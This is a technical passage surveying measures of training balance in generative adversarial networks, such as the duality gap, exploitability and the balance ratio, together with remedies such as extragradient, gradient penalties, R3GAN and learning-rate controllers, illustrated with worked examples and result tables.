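The game $xy$ shows the difference between the two kinds of measure. Suppose both players must now choose numbers between −1 and 1. The second player's best response to $x$ gives a payoff of $|x|$, and the first player's best response to $y$ gives $-|y|$. The duality gap is therefore $|x| + |y|$. The equilibrium payoff is 0, so a measure like the optimality gap would be the distance of the current payoff from 0:

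| Position $(x, y)$ | Payoff's distance from its equilibrium value | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

At (1, 0) the payoff is the same as at equilibrium, but the second player could raise it to 1 by moving to $y = 1$. If the players circle the equilibrium at a distance of 1, the payoff passes through zero four times per lap, while the duality gap never falls below 1. In the biased coin game, the two bad strategies that produced an even score had a duality gap of 1/3 + 1, or 4/3.

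In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2019) proposed monitoring GANs with the duality gap. They proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is at least as large as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. This divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and log 2 when they don't overlap.

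The proof halves each term of the standard objective. Against the best discriminator, the payoff is then the divergence minus $\log 2$. Against any fixed discriminator, a generator that copied the data exactly would make the payoff at most $-\log 2$. Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves at least the divergence. A true duality gap near zero therefore guarantees that the generated distribution is close to the real one, whereas an optimality gap near zero does not.

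Computing the exact gap requires finding two best responses, which is NP-hard for neural networks in general. Grnarova and colleagues instead estimate the best responses by pausing training and copying both networks. They train the copied discriminator against the frozen generator for a fixed number of steps, train the copied generator against the frozen discriminator, and take the difference between the two resulting payoffs. Starting the copies from the current weights saves time because they only have to learn what the current networks have not yet learned.

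The procedure needs separate datasets for training the GAN, training the copies and calculating the payoffs. Otherwise, a copied discriminator could look strong merely because it had memorised the images used to test it.

In experiments on toy data, the gap went to zero in stable runs and reached high values in unstable runs, where the generator kept jumping between clusters of points. In a GAN trained on MNIST, the generator got stuck producing a single digit. The gap levelled off above zero, so its flatness did not mean that training had finished. In another test, the data lay on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, a setting where ordinary GANs eventually collapse. The gap stayed small until about step 40,000 and then began to rise, so an engineer watching it would have known when to stop.

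The copies get only limited training, so they usually fall short of a true best response, which tends to make the estimate lower than the true gap. A large estimate is therefore stronger evidence of imbalance than a small estimate is of balance.

In their 2020 paper, Sidheekh and colleagues found a case where the estimate fails. Gradient training stops wherever the slope is zero, and the slope can be zero at points that are not equilibria. For example, take the payoff $y^2 - x^2$, with both numbers again between −1 and 1. At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, so copies that start there never move and the estimated gap is zero. But the true gap is 2, because the second player could raise the payoff to 1 by moving to either end of its range, and the first could lower it to −1 in the same way.

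They fix this by adding a little random noise to the copies' weights before training them. In this example, suppose the noise moves $x$ to 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies $x$ by 1.2, so it reaches the end of its range in 26 steps. If the payoff were $x^2 - y^2$ instead, (0, 0) would be a real equilibrium. The copies would return to it after the noise moved them, and the estimate would correctly stay close to zero.

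On toy data, the original estimate settled near zero in runs that had collapsed or diverged, while the estimate with noise stayed positive. The original estimate was also close to zero on MNIST when the GAN diverged. Grnarova and colleagues' estimate, however, did detect a collapsed generator on the same dataset. The original method seems to detect only some failures, depending on whether the networks have settled at a point where the slopes vanish. The amount of noise matters because more noise raises the estimated gap even for a healthy GAN. Sidheekh and colleagues suggest noise about as large as the standard deviation of the network's weights.

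The copies needed fewer than 200 training steps on the toy data, and the researchers used 400 for images. One estimate therefore takes roughly as much compute as a few hundred steps of ordinary training, which is practical every few thousand steps but not at every step.

A good GAN may not be at a Nash equilibrium, in which case even a perfectly calculated duality gap would be large. Noise can't fix this problem. In their 2021 paper, Sidheekh and colleagues repeated Farnia and Ozdaglar's frozen-discriminator test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and got the same result.

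The paper's alternative, the proximal duality gap, builds on Farnia and Ozdaglar's proximal equilibrium, with $\lambda$ setting the penalty on the discriminator's adjustments:

$$\text{DG}^\lambda(D, G) = \max_{D'} V(D', G) - \min_{G'} \max_{D'} \left[ V(D', G') - \lambda \lVert D' - D \rVert^2 \right]$$

If $\lambda$ is very large, the discriminator can barely move and the formula gives the ordinary duality gap. If $\lambda$ is zero, the discriminator can respond freely and the gap depends only on the generator. In the game $xy$, suppose the generator chooses $x = 0$ and the discriminator chooses $y = 1$. The ordinary gap is 1, because the generator could gain by changing $x$ while $y$ stays at 1. With $\lambda = 0$ the gap is 0, because $x = 0$ is already the generator's best choice against a discriminator that can respond. The $\lambda = 0$ gap is arguably the better measure for an image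 generator, which is used without the discriminator after training.

Sidheekh and colleagues compared both gaps with FID during the training of a Wasserstein GAN on three datasets. A useful gap should fall as FID falls, which gives a correlation close to 1:

| Dataset | Correlation of duality gap with FID | Correlation of proximal duality gap with FID |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.845 | 0.957 |
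| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.213 | 0.738 |
| CelebA celebrity faces | 0.263 | 0.699 |

The ordinary gap worked well on digits but was nearly useless on photographs and faces, possibly because the GAN trained on digits ended up closer to a Nash equilibrium. The proximal gap for digits stayed near zero until $\lambda$ reached about 10,000, while the proximal gap for the other two datasets rose sharply once $\lambda$ passed about 10.

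The improvement requires extra training, because the discriminator has to be trained further every time the copied generator changes. The researchers used 20 training steps each time. The method also requires choosing $\lambda$, and the paper leaves the best choice as an open question.

### Exploitability

Many two-player systems are not zero-sum, including the common non-saturating GAN. Sidheekh and colleagues got round this in their image experiments by scoring every GAN with the original zero-sum objective, whatever loss it had trained on. Exploitability, also known as NashConv, needs no such substitute, because it uses each player's own payoff. It adds up $\delta_i$, the gain still open to each player:

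$$\Phi(x) = \sum_i \delta_i(x)$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, the two current payoffs cancel in this sum, which leaves the duality gap. In a general-sum game, exploitability can be zero at an equilibrium that is bad for both players. If two friends prefer jazz but both go to the opera, neither gains by switching to jazz alone, so their exploitability is zero.

In coin matching, comparing every option is easy. When a strategy is a bid, a position or the weights of a network, the options are endless, and finding a best response is itself a training problem. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) describes two ways to approximate exploitability in such games without restarting this search after every update.

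One way to find good responses is to train a neural network that takes the players' current strategies as input and outputs a response for each player. As the strategies change, the network can reuse what it has learned. Another way is to keep several candidate responses for each player (ten in the experiments) and use whichever does best against the current strategies. In the game $xy$, the candidates −1 and 1 are enough for each player, because one of them is always a best response.

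Keeping several candidates can fail if one is better than the rest from the start, because the others are then never selected or trained and so don't improve. Martin and Sandholm therefore train all the candidates but weight them by rank, so that the best of ten gets ten times the weight of the worst. With enough processors to evaluate the candidates in parallel, the method runs about as fast as ordinary gradient training.

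The method is mainly meant for training players rather than monitoring them. It trains the strategies to reduce the approximate exploitability and the responses to increase it, and it outperformed earlier methods on a range of continuous games and on GAN training. But the approximate exploitability has the same bias as the estimated duality gap. A response that is worse than the best one understates what a player could gain, so a low value may only mean that the responses are weak.

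### The balance ratio

The balance ratio doesn't involve equilibrium at all. As a formula, the share of the discriminator's real-versus-fake score difference that one generator update closes is

$$\text{BR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D(G_{\text{after}}(z))] - \mathbb{E}[D(G_{\text{before}}(z))]}{\mathbb{E}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[D(G_{\text{before}}(z))]}$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $z$ is the generator's random input, and the discriminator $D$ stays fixed while the generator updates. Suppose real images score 2.0 on average and fakes score −1.0, a difference of 3.0. After one update, the same random inputs produce fakes that score 0.2 on average. The generator has closed 1.2 of the 3.0, so the ratio is 40%. This lies between the two warning levels, 30% (below it, the generator is too weak) and 80% (above it, the discriminator is too weak).

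The calculation takes little compute because it only requires generating and scoring one more batch of images after the update. But the ratio depends on the size of the step as well as the strength of the players. For small steps, doubling the generator's learning rate roughly doubles the ratio, so the 30% and 80% levels may not apply to other setups. The ratio also becomes erratic as the fakes approach the real images. If real images score 2.0 and fakes score 1.9, an improvement of 0.1 gives a ratio of 100%. In an ideal GAN, the two scores are equal and the ratio is undefined.

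The evidence for the ratio comes from GANs with many connections removed. *Balanced Training for Sparse GANs* varies the density of each network, meaning the share of connections it keeps, for GANs trained on CIFAR-10. The FID scores show that the strongest discriminator was often not the best one:

| Generator density | Discriminator equally dense | Discriminator at 50% | Discriminator at 100% |
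|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.75 | 21.73 | 26.79 |
| 20% | 19.04 | 16.69 | 19.65 |
| 30% | 15.05 | 13.48 | 14.38 |

When the generator kept only 10% of its connections (10% density), a full discriminator was no better than one also cut to 10%. The paper's explanation is that weak discriminators can't give the generator useful information, while strong ones may learn too fast for it to keep up. With a stronger generator, at 50% density, the full discriminator gave the best FID (11.91).

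The balance ratio followed these differences, with denser discriminators producing lower ratios throughout training. When the discriminator had a density of only 10%, the ratio first rose and then swung wildly, after which FID suddenly got worse. The ratio is therefore a plausible early warning of collapse.

Matching the generator's and discriminator's densities doesn't always balance them. On CIFAR-10, matching did worse than using a discriminator at 50% density in all three rows of the table. On STL-10, another set of photographs, matching gave the best result for the generator at 10% density, with an FID of 48.18, compared with 50.36 for a discriminator at 50% density and 52.48 for a full one.

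### Playing saved checkpoints against each other

All these measures describe the networks at one moment or over a single update, so they don't show whether the current networks would beat earlier ones. A win rate between the current players doesn't show this either, because it can stay level while both sides improve, stay the same, or cycle through the same strategies.

To separate these cases, engineers can save copies of both networks during training, called checkpoints, and play every saved generator against every saved discriminator. The following invented win rates, which give the share of images that the discriminator misjudges, show how the results might differ:

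| Match | Both sides improve | Neither side changes | The two sides circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and discriminator of the same age | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Late generator, early discriminator | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| Early generator, late discriminator | 5% | 30% | 45% |

The current win rate is 30% in every column. If both sides have improved, the late networks easily beat the early ones. If they are cycling through the same strategies, an old opponent can be harder to beat than a new one. For example, an early generator that made only 7s might fool a late discriminator that has since concentrated on 3s.

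In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) matched 20 generators against 20 discriminators from a single training run on photographs of house numbers. In each match, the discriminator judged a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and the generator won a point for every mistake the discriminator made. Including real images prevented a discriminator from winning by calling everything fake. The generators' average win rates rose during training, roughly in line with an established score of image quality.

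A full table of 20 by 20 checkpoints needs 400 matches, and the number grows with the square of the number of checkpoints. To reduce the number of matches, Olsson and colleagues used a rating system from chess, which ranks players without requiring them all to play each other. Beating a strong opponent raises a player's rating more than beating a weak one. When they left out all matches between checkpoints from very different stages of training, the average win rate no longer showed the generators' progress, but the ratings still did.

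The method also works on data for which no good recognition network exists. The researchers trained a GAN on 70,000 hand-drawn apples and compared the ratings with two scores that relied on a network trained on house numbers. One score was best for the untrained generator. The other, a version of FID, stopped improving at iteration 1,300, although the drawings continued to get better and the ratings kept rising.

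Each row or column of such a table also roughly indicates exploitability. A generator's worst result against any saved discriminator shows at least how badly an opponent could beat it. Grnarova and colleagues use this as a shortcut for estimating the duality gap, choosing the most damaging opponent from the saved checkpoints instead of training a new one. Sidheekh and colleagues object that the worst possible opponent may never have appeared during training, so a player can beat every checkpoint in the table and still lose to a new opponent.

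The ratings are also relative, so they have no meaning outside the group of networks that played. Because the discriminators judged images one at a time, a generator that produced only a few convincing images could still earn a high rating.

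## Fixed remedies: update rules, learning rates and gradient penalties

Engineers choose some remedies for imbalance before training starts. These settings may follow a schedule, but they don't respond to how well the two players are doing. An engineer can change the rule for updating the players, how much training each player gets, or how steeply the discriminator's score may change between similar images.

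### Update rules that look ahead

Plain simultaneous steps spiral outwards in the game $xy$ because each player responds to a position that the other is about to leave. Extragradient corrects for this with a trial step. Both players take an ordinary step, measure the slopes at the point they reach, then go back and take the real step using those slopes:

$$x' = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y' = y_t + \eta x_t$$

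$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y', \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x'$$

Suppose the players start at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ with a step size of 0.1. The trial step takes them to (1, 0.1), where the slope is 0.1 in the $x$ direction and 1 in the $y$ direction. They then return to the start and use these slopes to move to (0.99, 0.1). That point is 0.995 from the equilibrium, while a plain step would have left them 1.005 away.

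Substituting the trial values into the second line gives $x_{t+1} = (1-\eta^2)x_t - \eta y_t$, with a matching formula for $y$. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, which is 0.9901 for a step size of 0.1. After 100 steps, the players are at 0.61 times their original distance. Plain steps on the payoff $xy + 0.05x^2 - 0.05y^2$ gave the same figure earlier because the two updates are identical, so looking ahead has the same effect as adding the curvature that $xy$ lacks.

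The drawback is that every step needs two gradient computations per player instead of one. Optimistic gradient descent avoids the second computation by remembering the previous gradient and assuming that the latest change will continue:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(2x_t - x_{t-1})$$

If $y$ has just risen from 0.1 to 0.2, the first player acts as though it were already 0.3. In the same example, this method also brings the players to 0.61 times their original distance after 100 steps, with half as many gradient computations as extragradient. It works with step sizes up to about 0.58 in this game, compared with 1 for extragradient.

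Both methods converge in smooth convex-concave games if the steps are small enough. Games between neural networks aren't convex-concave, and the exponential lower bound of Bernasconi and colleagues applies to these methods too, since they use only gradients. GAN training also estimates each gradient from a small batch of images. If the errors in successive batches are independent, the combination $2y_t - y_{t-1}$ has five times the variance of a single estimate.

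Results in practice are mixed at best. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Flow Models* that an optimistic optimiser was ineffective for training a large image generator. Keeping a running average of the generator's weights did help, and the averaged weights produced much better images than the latest ones. Averaging takes little compute and doesn't alter the game.

### Consensus optimisation

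Consensus optimisation gives both players a shared reason to settle down. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, add the same penalty to both players' losses, based on how steep the payoff $f$ is for each of them:

$$L = \tfrac12\left(\lVert \nabla_x f \rVert^2 + \lVert \nabla_y f \rVert^2\right)$$

The penalty has weight $\gamma$. In the game $xy$, $L$ equals $(x^2+y^2)/2$, so it pulls both players straight towards the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.1$, the update is again identical to extragradient's. With the same step size and $\gamma = 1$, 100 steps bring the players about 20,000 times closer to the equilibrium.

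The reason for the penalty is easiest to see from eigenvalues. Close to an equilibrium, the players' movement is a combination of simple motions, each described by a complex number called an eigenvalue. Its real part gives the rate at which the motion shrinks (if negative) or grows (if positive), and its imaginary part gives the speed at which it circles. When all the real parts are negative, simultaneous steps of size $h$ converge only if

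$$h < \frac{2\,|\text{real part}|}{|\text{eigenvalue}|^2}$$

for every eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of $-1 + i$ allows steps of up to 1, but $-0.01 + i$ allows only about 0.02. A game that mostly circles therefore needs tiny steps, and progress is slow.

Mescheder and colleagues measured the eigenvalues of a small GAN that was learning to match eight clusters of points on a ring. Near the equilibrium, most eigenvalues had real parts close to zero, and the consensus optimisation penalty made those real parts more negative. With plain updates, the GAN was still jumping between clusters after 20,000 steps, while consensus optimisation led it to settle on all eight. On CIFAR-10 photographs, consensus optimisation kept both losses almost constant and produced slightly better images than alternating updates.

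The convergence proof covers only zero-sum games in which the players start near a local equilibrium. The method can still converge to a point that isn't an equilibrium, since $L$ is zero wherever the gradients are zero. In the game $y^2 - x^2$ from the previous section, (0, 0) is the worst point for both players, yet they converge to it for any $\gamma$ above 1/2. The method also takes more computation, because differentiating the length of a gradient requires a second round of backpropagation. Small batches give a biased estimate of $L$, although the bias shrinks as the batches grow.

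### Training one side more than the other

A simpler option is to give the discriminator several updates for each generator update, or a higher learning rate. Neither brings the players to equilibrium in the game $xy$. If the first player takes steps of 0.1 and the second takes steps of 0.4, with simultaneous updates they spiral outwards as fast as if both took steps of 0.2, because only the product of the two step sizes matters. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, show that alternating updates don't reach equilibrium either. Extra discriminator updates act like larger steps, and the players keep orbiting.

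*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) makes the theoretical case for unequal learning rates. If the discriminator learns much faster than the generator, it stays close to its best response. The generator then faces something like a single fixed loss, which gradient descent can handle.

The theorem needs several assumptions to make this precise:

- Both learning rates shrink towards zero, and the generator's shrinks faster. For example, the discriminator's rate after $n$ steps could be $n^{-2/3}$ and the generator's $1/n$. The discriminator would then learn 10 times as fast after 1,000 steps and 100 times as fast after a million.
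- For any fixed generator, the discriminator's training settles on a stable response, and a small change in the generator changes that response only slightly.
- A generator that always faces this response has a stable point of its own.
- Neither network's weights grow without limit.

Under these conditions, training converges to a local equilibrium, which may not produce good images. The theorem doesn't cover fixed ratios such as four to one, the kind engineers use in practice, and it gives no rule for choosing one.

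The condition on the discriminator's response fails in $xy$, because the best $y$ jumps whenever $x$ changes sign. If the range of $y$ is unlimited, there is no best $y$. Mescheder and colleagues found that two-time-scale updates didn't help in this case. The evidence from image GANs isn't encouraging either. Jelassi and colleagues got their best images when the discriminator's learning rate was no higher than the generator's, and Lin and colleagues found unequal rates ineffective.

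### Wasserstein critics

The best amount of discriminator training depends on the loss. With the original GAN loss, a perfect discriminator can leave the generator with no gradient to learn from. A Wasserstein GAN avoids this by measuring how far the generated data would have to move to match the real data.

The smallest example is the Dirac-GAN, which Mescheder and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper. Every real data point is the number 0, and the generator produces a single number $\theta$. The discriminator, which Wasserstein GANs call a critic, gives a number $x$ the score $-\psi x$, where $\psi$ is its only weight. With a linear loss, the payoff is the real score minus the fake score:

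$$0 - (-\psi\theta) = \psi\theta$$

This is $xy$ again, with the generator choosing $\theta$ and the critic choosing $\psi$. If $\psi$ must lie between −1 and 1, the best critic chooses 1 when $\theta$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The payoff is then $|\theta|$, the distance between the fake and real data. The Jensen-Shannon divergence behind the original loss is log 2 for every $\theta$ except 0, so it doesn't measure how far the fake data is from the real data.

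Against the best critic, the generator always has a slope of size 1 pointing towards the real data. Training the critic more therefore gives the generator a better signal, and the original Wasserstein recipe uses five critic updates per generator update. This seems to conflict with the advice to hold a strong discriminator back, but that advice applies to losses whose slope vanishes when the discriminator is too good. (It can still apply if the critic memorises the training images.)

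However, five updates may not be enough near the equilibrium. Suppose the generator has overshot to $\theta = -0.05$ while $\psi$ is still 1, and both players use a learning rate of 0.1. Five critic updates lower $\psi$ only to 0.975, so the generator moves further away, to about −0.15. By the time $\psi$ changes sign, $\theta$ has reached −0.44. Mescheder and colleagues prove that Wasserstein GANs with a fixed number of critic updates do not always converge. They converge if the critic trains to completion before each generator update, but that takes far too much computation for large networks.

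The critic also needs a limit on its slope, since it could otherwise increase the payoff indefinitely by raising $\psi$. A function is called Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The original method imposes this limit by clipping every weight to a narrow range. A later version, WGAN-GP, penalises the critic when the length of its gradient with respect to its input differs from 1.

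Spectral normalisation instead divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. If a layer stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.5, dividing by 3 leaves factors of 1 and 0.17. With the usual activation functions, no layer can then amplify a change, so the whole network can't either. Using a running estimate of the largest factor keeps the amount of computation low.

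These limits stop the critic's slope from growing too large, but they don't make it fall to zero once the generator has matched the data. WGAN-GP pushes the slope back towards 1 at that point, which drives the generator away from the correct solution. In the Dirac-GAN, spectral normalisation would divide the critic's only weight by its absolute value, leaving 1 or −1 and never 0. Larger networks are flexible enough to be flat around the real data, but the normalisation doesn't push them towards this.

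### Zero-centred gradient penalties

A zero-centred gradient penalty does encourage this. It adds a cost proportional to the squared length of the discriminator's slope, so the cheapest slope is zero. In the Dirac-GAN the slope has size $\psi$, and the discriminator now maximises

$$\psi\theta - \tfrac{g}{2}\psi^2$$

where $g$ is the strength of the penalty. The generator's loss doesn't change. If both players take very small steps, their movement follows

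$$\dot\theta = -\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = \theta - g\psi$$

where a dot means the rate of change. To find the eigenvalues, suppose both quantities change in proportion to $e^{zt}$. The first equation then gives $\psi = -z\theta$. Putting this into the second gives $-z^2\theta = \theta + gz\theta$, or

$$z^2 + gz + 1 = 0$$

Without a penalty, $z = \pm i$. The real part is zero, so the players circle for ever, and steps of any finite size make them spiral outwards. For any positive $g$, both solutions have a negative real part, so small enough steps bring the players to equilibrium. The strength of the penalty still matters a great deal. The last column below gives the result of 100 simultaneous steps of 0.1 from $\theta = 1$, $\psi = 0$:

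| Penalty strength $g$ | Eigenvalues | Final distance, as a multiple of the starting distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm i$ | 1.64 |
| 1 | $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$ | 0.008 |
| 2 | $-1$ (twice) | 0.0004 |
| 10 | $-0.10$ and $-9.90$ | 0.37 |

A penalty of 10 keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator barely moves. With a penalty above about 20, steps of this size overshoot and training diverges.

Mescheder and colleagues explain the circling intuitively. As the generator approaches the real data, the discriminator grows steeper. It is steepest when the generator arrives, so it pushes the generator past the target. Without a penalty, the discriminator's loss does not push it to flatten out, even if the generator matches the data exactly. With a penalty, the discriminator's best response is $\psi = \theta/g$, which shrinks smoothly to zero as the generator approaches the data. The two-time-scale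 theorem assumes this kind of smooth response.

The Dirac-GAN is artificial, but image GANs may share its convergence problem. In *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017), Nagarajan and Kolter prove that ordinary GANs converge near the equilibrium under certain conditions, one of which is that the real and generated data occupy the same region there. The Dirac-GAN breaks this condition because a generator that is even slightly wrong doesn't overlap the data at all. An image GAN is likely to break it too if photographs lie on a thin sheet, as Arjovsky and Bottou assume. Even if the data spread slightly beyond the sheet, Mescheder and colleagues expect eigenvalues very close to those that produce pure circling.

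They prove that penalising the discriminator's slope on real images alone, or on generated images alone, is enough for convergence in more general GANs. (Adding random noise to all the images also works in the Dirac-GAN.) The proof is limited to cases where the generator can reproduce the data exactly and training starts close to the equilibrium, but a new GAN starts far from it.

### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, used these penalties to build an image generator called R3GAN without the many tricks that earlier GANs relied on. Its loss is relativistic, which means that the discriminator compares each generated image with a real one instead of scoring it alone. With high scores meaning "real", the payoff is

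$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\left(1 + e^{-(D(x) - D(G(z)))}\right)\right]$$

The discriminator raises this by widening the score difference, and the generator lowers it by closing or reversing the difference. (The paper writes the scores the other way round, which gives the same game.)

The comparison is meant to prevent mode collapse. If one boundary separates all the real images from all the fakes, an ordinary GAN lets the generator move every fake just across it, perhaps to the same place. Comparing fakes with individual real images in effect creates a boundary near each real image. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the relativistic loss has no local minimum at which the generator is missing part of the data. But they also prove that this loss doesn't always converge, since in the Dirac-GAN it leads to the same circling as before. They therefore add two zero-centred penalties:

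$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\lVert \nabla_x D \rVert^2\right], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}\left[\lVert \nabla_x D \rVert^2\right]$$

To test each part, they trained small networks on StackedMNIST, whose images combine three handwritten digits and so fall into 1,000 categories. In the last column, zero would mean that the generator produced every category equally often:

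| Loss | Penalties | Categories produced | Divergence from equal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Standard | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |
| Standard | $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |

In this test, the two penalties kept training stable, while the relativistic loss made the generated images more varied. In theory, either penalty is enough near the equilibrium, but $R_1$ alone failed here because that guarantee doesn't cover the whole of training. Early on, the fakes are far from the real images, so flattening the discriminator around the real ones has little effect on its slope around the fakes. That slope exploded in the failed runs, and with the relativistic loss, no penalty strength between 0.1 and 100 prevented it. $R_1$ alone doesn't always fail, however. The successful StyleGAN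 series used it, as did a stripped-down StyleGAN2 that Huang and colleagues trained stably on photographs of faces.

R3GAN started from that stripped-down network. Removing StyleGAN2's special features raised FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a more modern network design lowered it further to 7.05. Most of the gain came from the network design. The paper credits the loss with making training stable enough to change the design, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include the modern network with the old loss.

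With full training and tuned settings, the FID on faces fell to 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. R3GAN also beat the diffusion models in the comparison, which date mostly from 2020 to 2022 and need many passes through a network for each image:

| Dataset | R3GAN's FID (one pass) | Best diffusion model's FID | Passes for the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 × 256 pixels | 2.75 | 4.98 | 200 |
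| Faces, 64 × 64 pixels | 1.95 | 2.39 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.48 | 35 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 2.09 | 2.23 | 79 |

StyleGAN-XL, another GAN, achieved a better FID on ImageNet, 1.52. However, its discriminator uses a network pretrained to classify ImageNet, which can improve FID without making the images look better to people.

R3GAN still needed tuning. The final penalty strength ranged from 0.005 on CIFAR-10 to 15 on face photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, a factor of 3,000. Even between face photographs at 64 × 64 and 256 × 256 pixels, it differed by a factor of 75. In every run, the penalty started at ten times its final strength and fell on a fixed schedule, because stronger smoothing helps while the fakes are still far from the real images. Huang and colleagues also tried applying the penalties only once every eight batches to save computation. FID became slightly worse on photographs,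 and training failed to converge on StackedMNIST and several toy datasets.

### Speech and transformers

A similar combination works for speech. *RAF* (Lee and Choi, 2026) trains vocoders, which turn a compact description of sound frequencies into an audible waveform. The discriminator compares each generated waveform with the matching recording and learns to predict the difference in quality, as measured partly by pretrained speech networks. Both zero-centred penalties apply only at every seventh step.

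In a shorter test, adding the penalties raised PESQ, a standard score for speech quality, from 3.32 to 3.49, and a score that predicts listeners' ratings from 3.45 to 3.52. The gains are modest, and the vocoder trained successfully without the penalties, unlike the unstable runs on StackedMNIST. This may be because the vocoder's other losses tie its output directly to the correct recording, so it depends less on the discriminator.

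Lee and Choi used early training logs to choose a penalty strength that kept the norm of the discriminator's gradient below 1. They also chose the factors that put the quality measures on a common scale by hand. The same values worked for three vocoders. For one of them, full training took 9.4 days instead of 5.9, partly because of the penalties. Training it for half as many steps took 4.8 days and still gave better results than the older method.

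Large transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have been harder to train this way. Lin and colleagues used the relativistic loss with both penalties on a standard transformer, and training diverged at all three penalty strengths they tried. They attribute this to the generator drifting between many equally good ways of matching random inputs to images, because a GAN's loss specifies which images the generator should produce but not which input should produce which image.

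Their adversarial flow models remove this freedom by making the random input the same size as the image and adding a transport loss to the generator:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert G(z) - z \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of values in the image. Suppose the inputs are −1 and 1 and the data are −3 and 3. Sending each input to the nearer data point gives an average loss of 4, while swapping the assignments gives 16, so only the first assignment minimises the loss.

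The transport loss also conflicts with the GAN loss, since it is smallest when the generator returns its random input. After 20 passes through the data at the middle penalty strength, FID was 175 with no transport loss, about 54 with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and 157 with a weight of 0.5. The weight also had to fall during training. After 100 passes, a constant weight of 0.2 gave an FID of 29.4, while lowering it gradually to 0.01 gave 8.5.

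The largest standard model reached an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, generating each image in a single pass. A version four times as deep reached 1.94. To reduce the computation needed for the penalties, Lin and colleagues estimated the discriminator's slope by adding slight noise to an image and measuring how much the score changed. They did this for only a quarter of each batch.

Even with these remedies, the discriminator could still get too far ahead. When training without other aids stalled, the researchers replaced the discriminator with an earlier saved copy, testing several by hand to find one that worked.

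## Adjusting learning rate, data or network size from a running measurement

A setting chosen before training can't suit the whole run if the balance between the two sides keeps shifting. A controller instead takes a measurement at regular intervals during training, compares it with a target and adjusts one setting, usually one of the discriminator's. Adjusting one side is normally enough, because holding the discriminator back gives the generator time to catch up, and strengthening it does the opposite.

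Three controllers for GANs have detailed published results:

| Controller | What it measures | Target | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-aware scheduler | The discriminator's loss | Its loss in an ideal GAN | The discriminator's learning rate |
| ADAPT | The balance ratio | 0.45 to 0.55 | The number of connections in the discriminator |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | How many training images the discriminator scores as real | 80% | How often the discriminator sees distorted images |

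Engineers also have to choose how strongly the controller reacts. *Ctrl-A* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts data augmentation (random changes to the training images) to hold a ratio of losses at a target. The paper tests reaction strengths of 0.25, 1 and 4 by moving the target from 1.5 to 1.0 and back during training. Stronger reactions are faster but less stable, and the paper settles on a strength of 1.

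### The gap-aware learning-rate scheduler

Hazimeh and Ponomareva designed their scheduler to keep the optimality gap small, but it also uses the direction of the gap. If the discriminator's loss $V$ is below its ideal value $V^*$, the discriminator is ahead, so the scheduler lowers its learning rate. If the loss is above $V^*$, the scheduler raises the rate. The generator's learning rate stays the same. The discriminator's rate is multiplied by

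$$\min\left\{f_{\max}^{\,(V-V^*)/x_{\max}},\; f_{\max}\right\} \quad \text{if } V \ge V^*$$

$$\max\left\{h_{\min}^{\,(V^*-V)/x_{\min}},\; h_{\min}\right\} \quad \text{if } V < V^*$$

By default, $f_{\max}$ is 2 and $h_{\min}$ is 0.1, so the rate can at most double or fall to a tenth. The values $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$ set how far the loss must move before the multiplier reaches those limits. Both are 10% of $V^*$ for non-saturating and least-squares GANs, and 0.1 for Wasserstein GANs, where $V^*$ is zero.

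A non-saturating GAN has an ideal loss of 1.386, so the limits lie 0.139 either side of it:

| Discriminator's loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.30 | 0.24 |
| 1.386 | 1 |
| 1.45 | 1.38 |
| 1.60 | 2 |

A loss of 1.30 is 62% of the way to the lower limit, so the scheduler multiplies the discriminator's learning rate by $0.1^{0.62}$, or 0.24. A loss of 1.45 is 46% of the way to the upper limit, so it multiplies the rate by $2^{0.46}$, or 1.38. The scheduler slows the discriminator much more sharply than it speeds it up. In trials on MNIST, allowing a tenfold increase could make training unstable, but allowing a tenfold decrease caused no problems.

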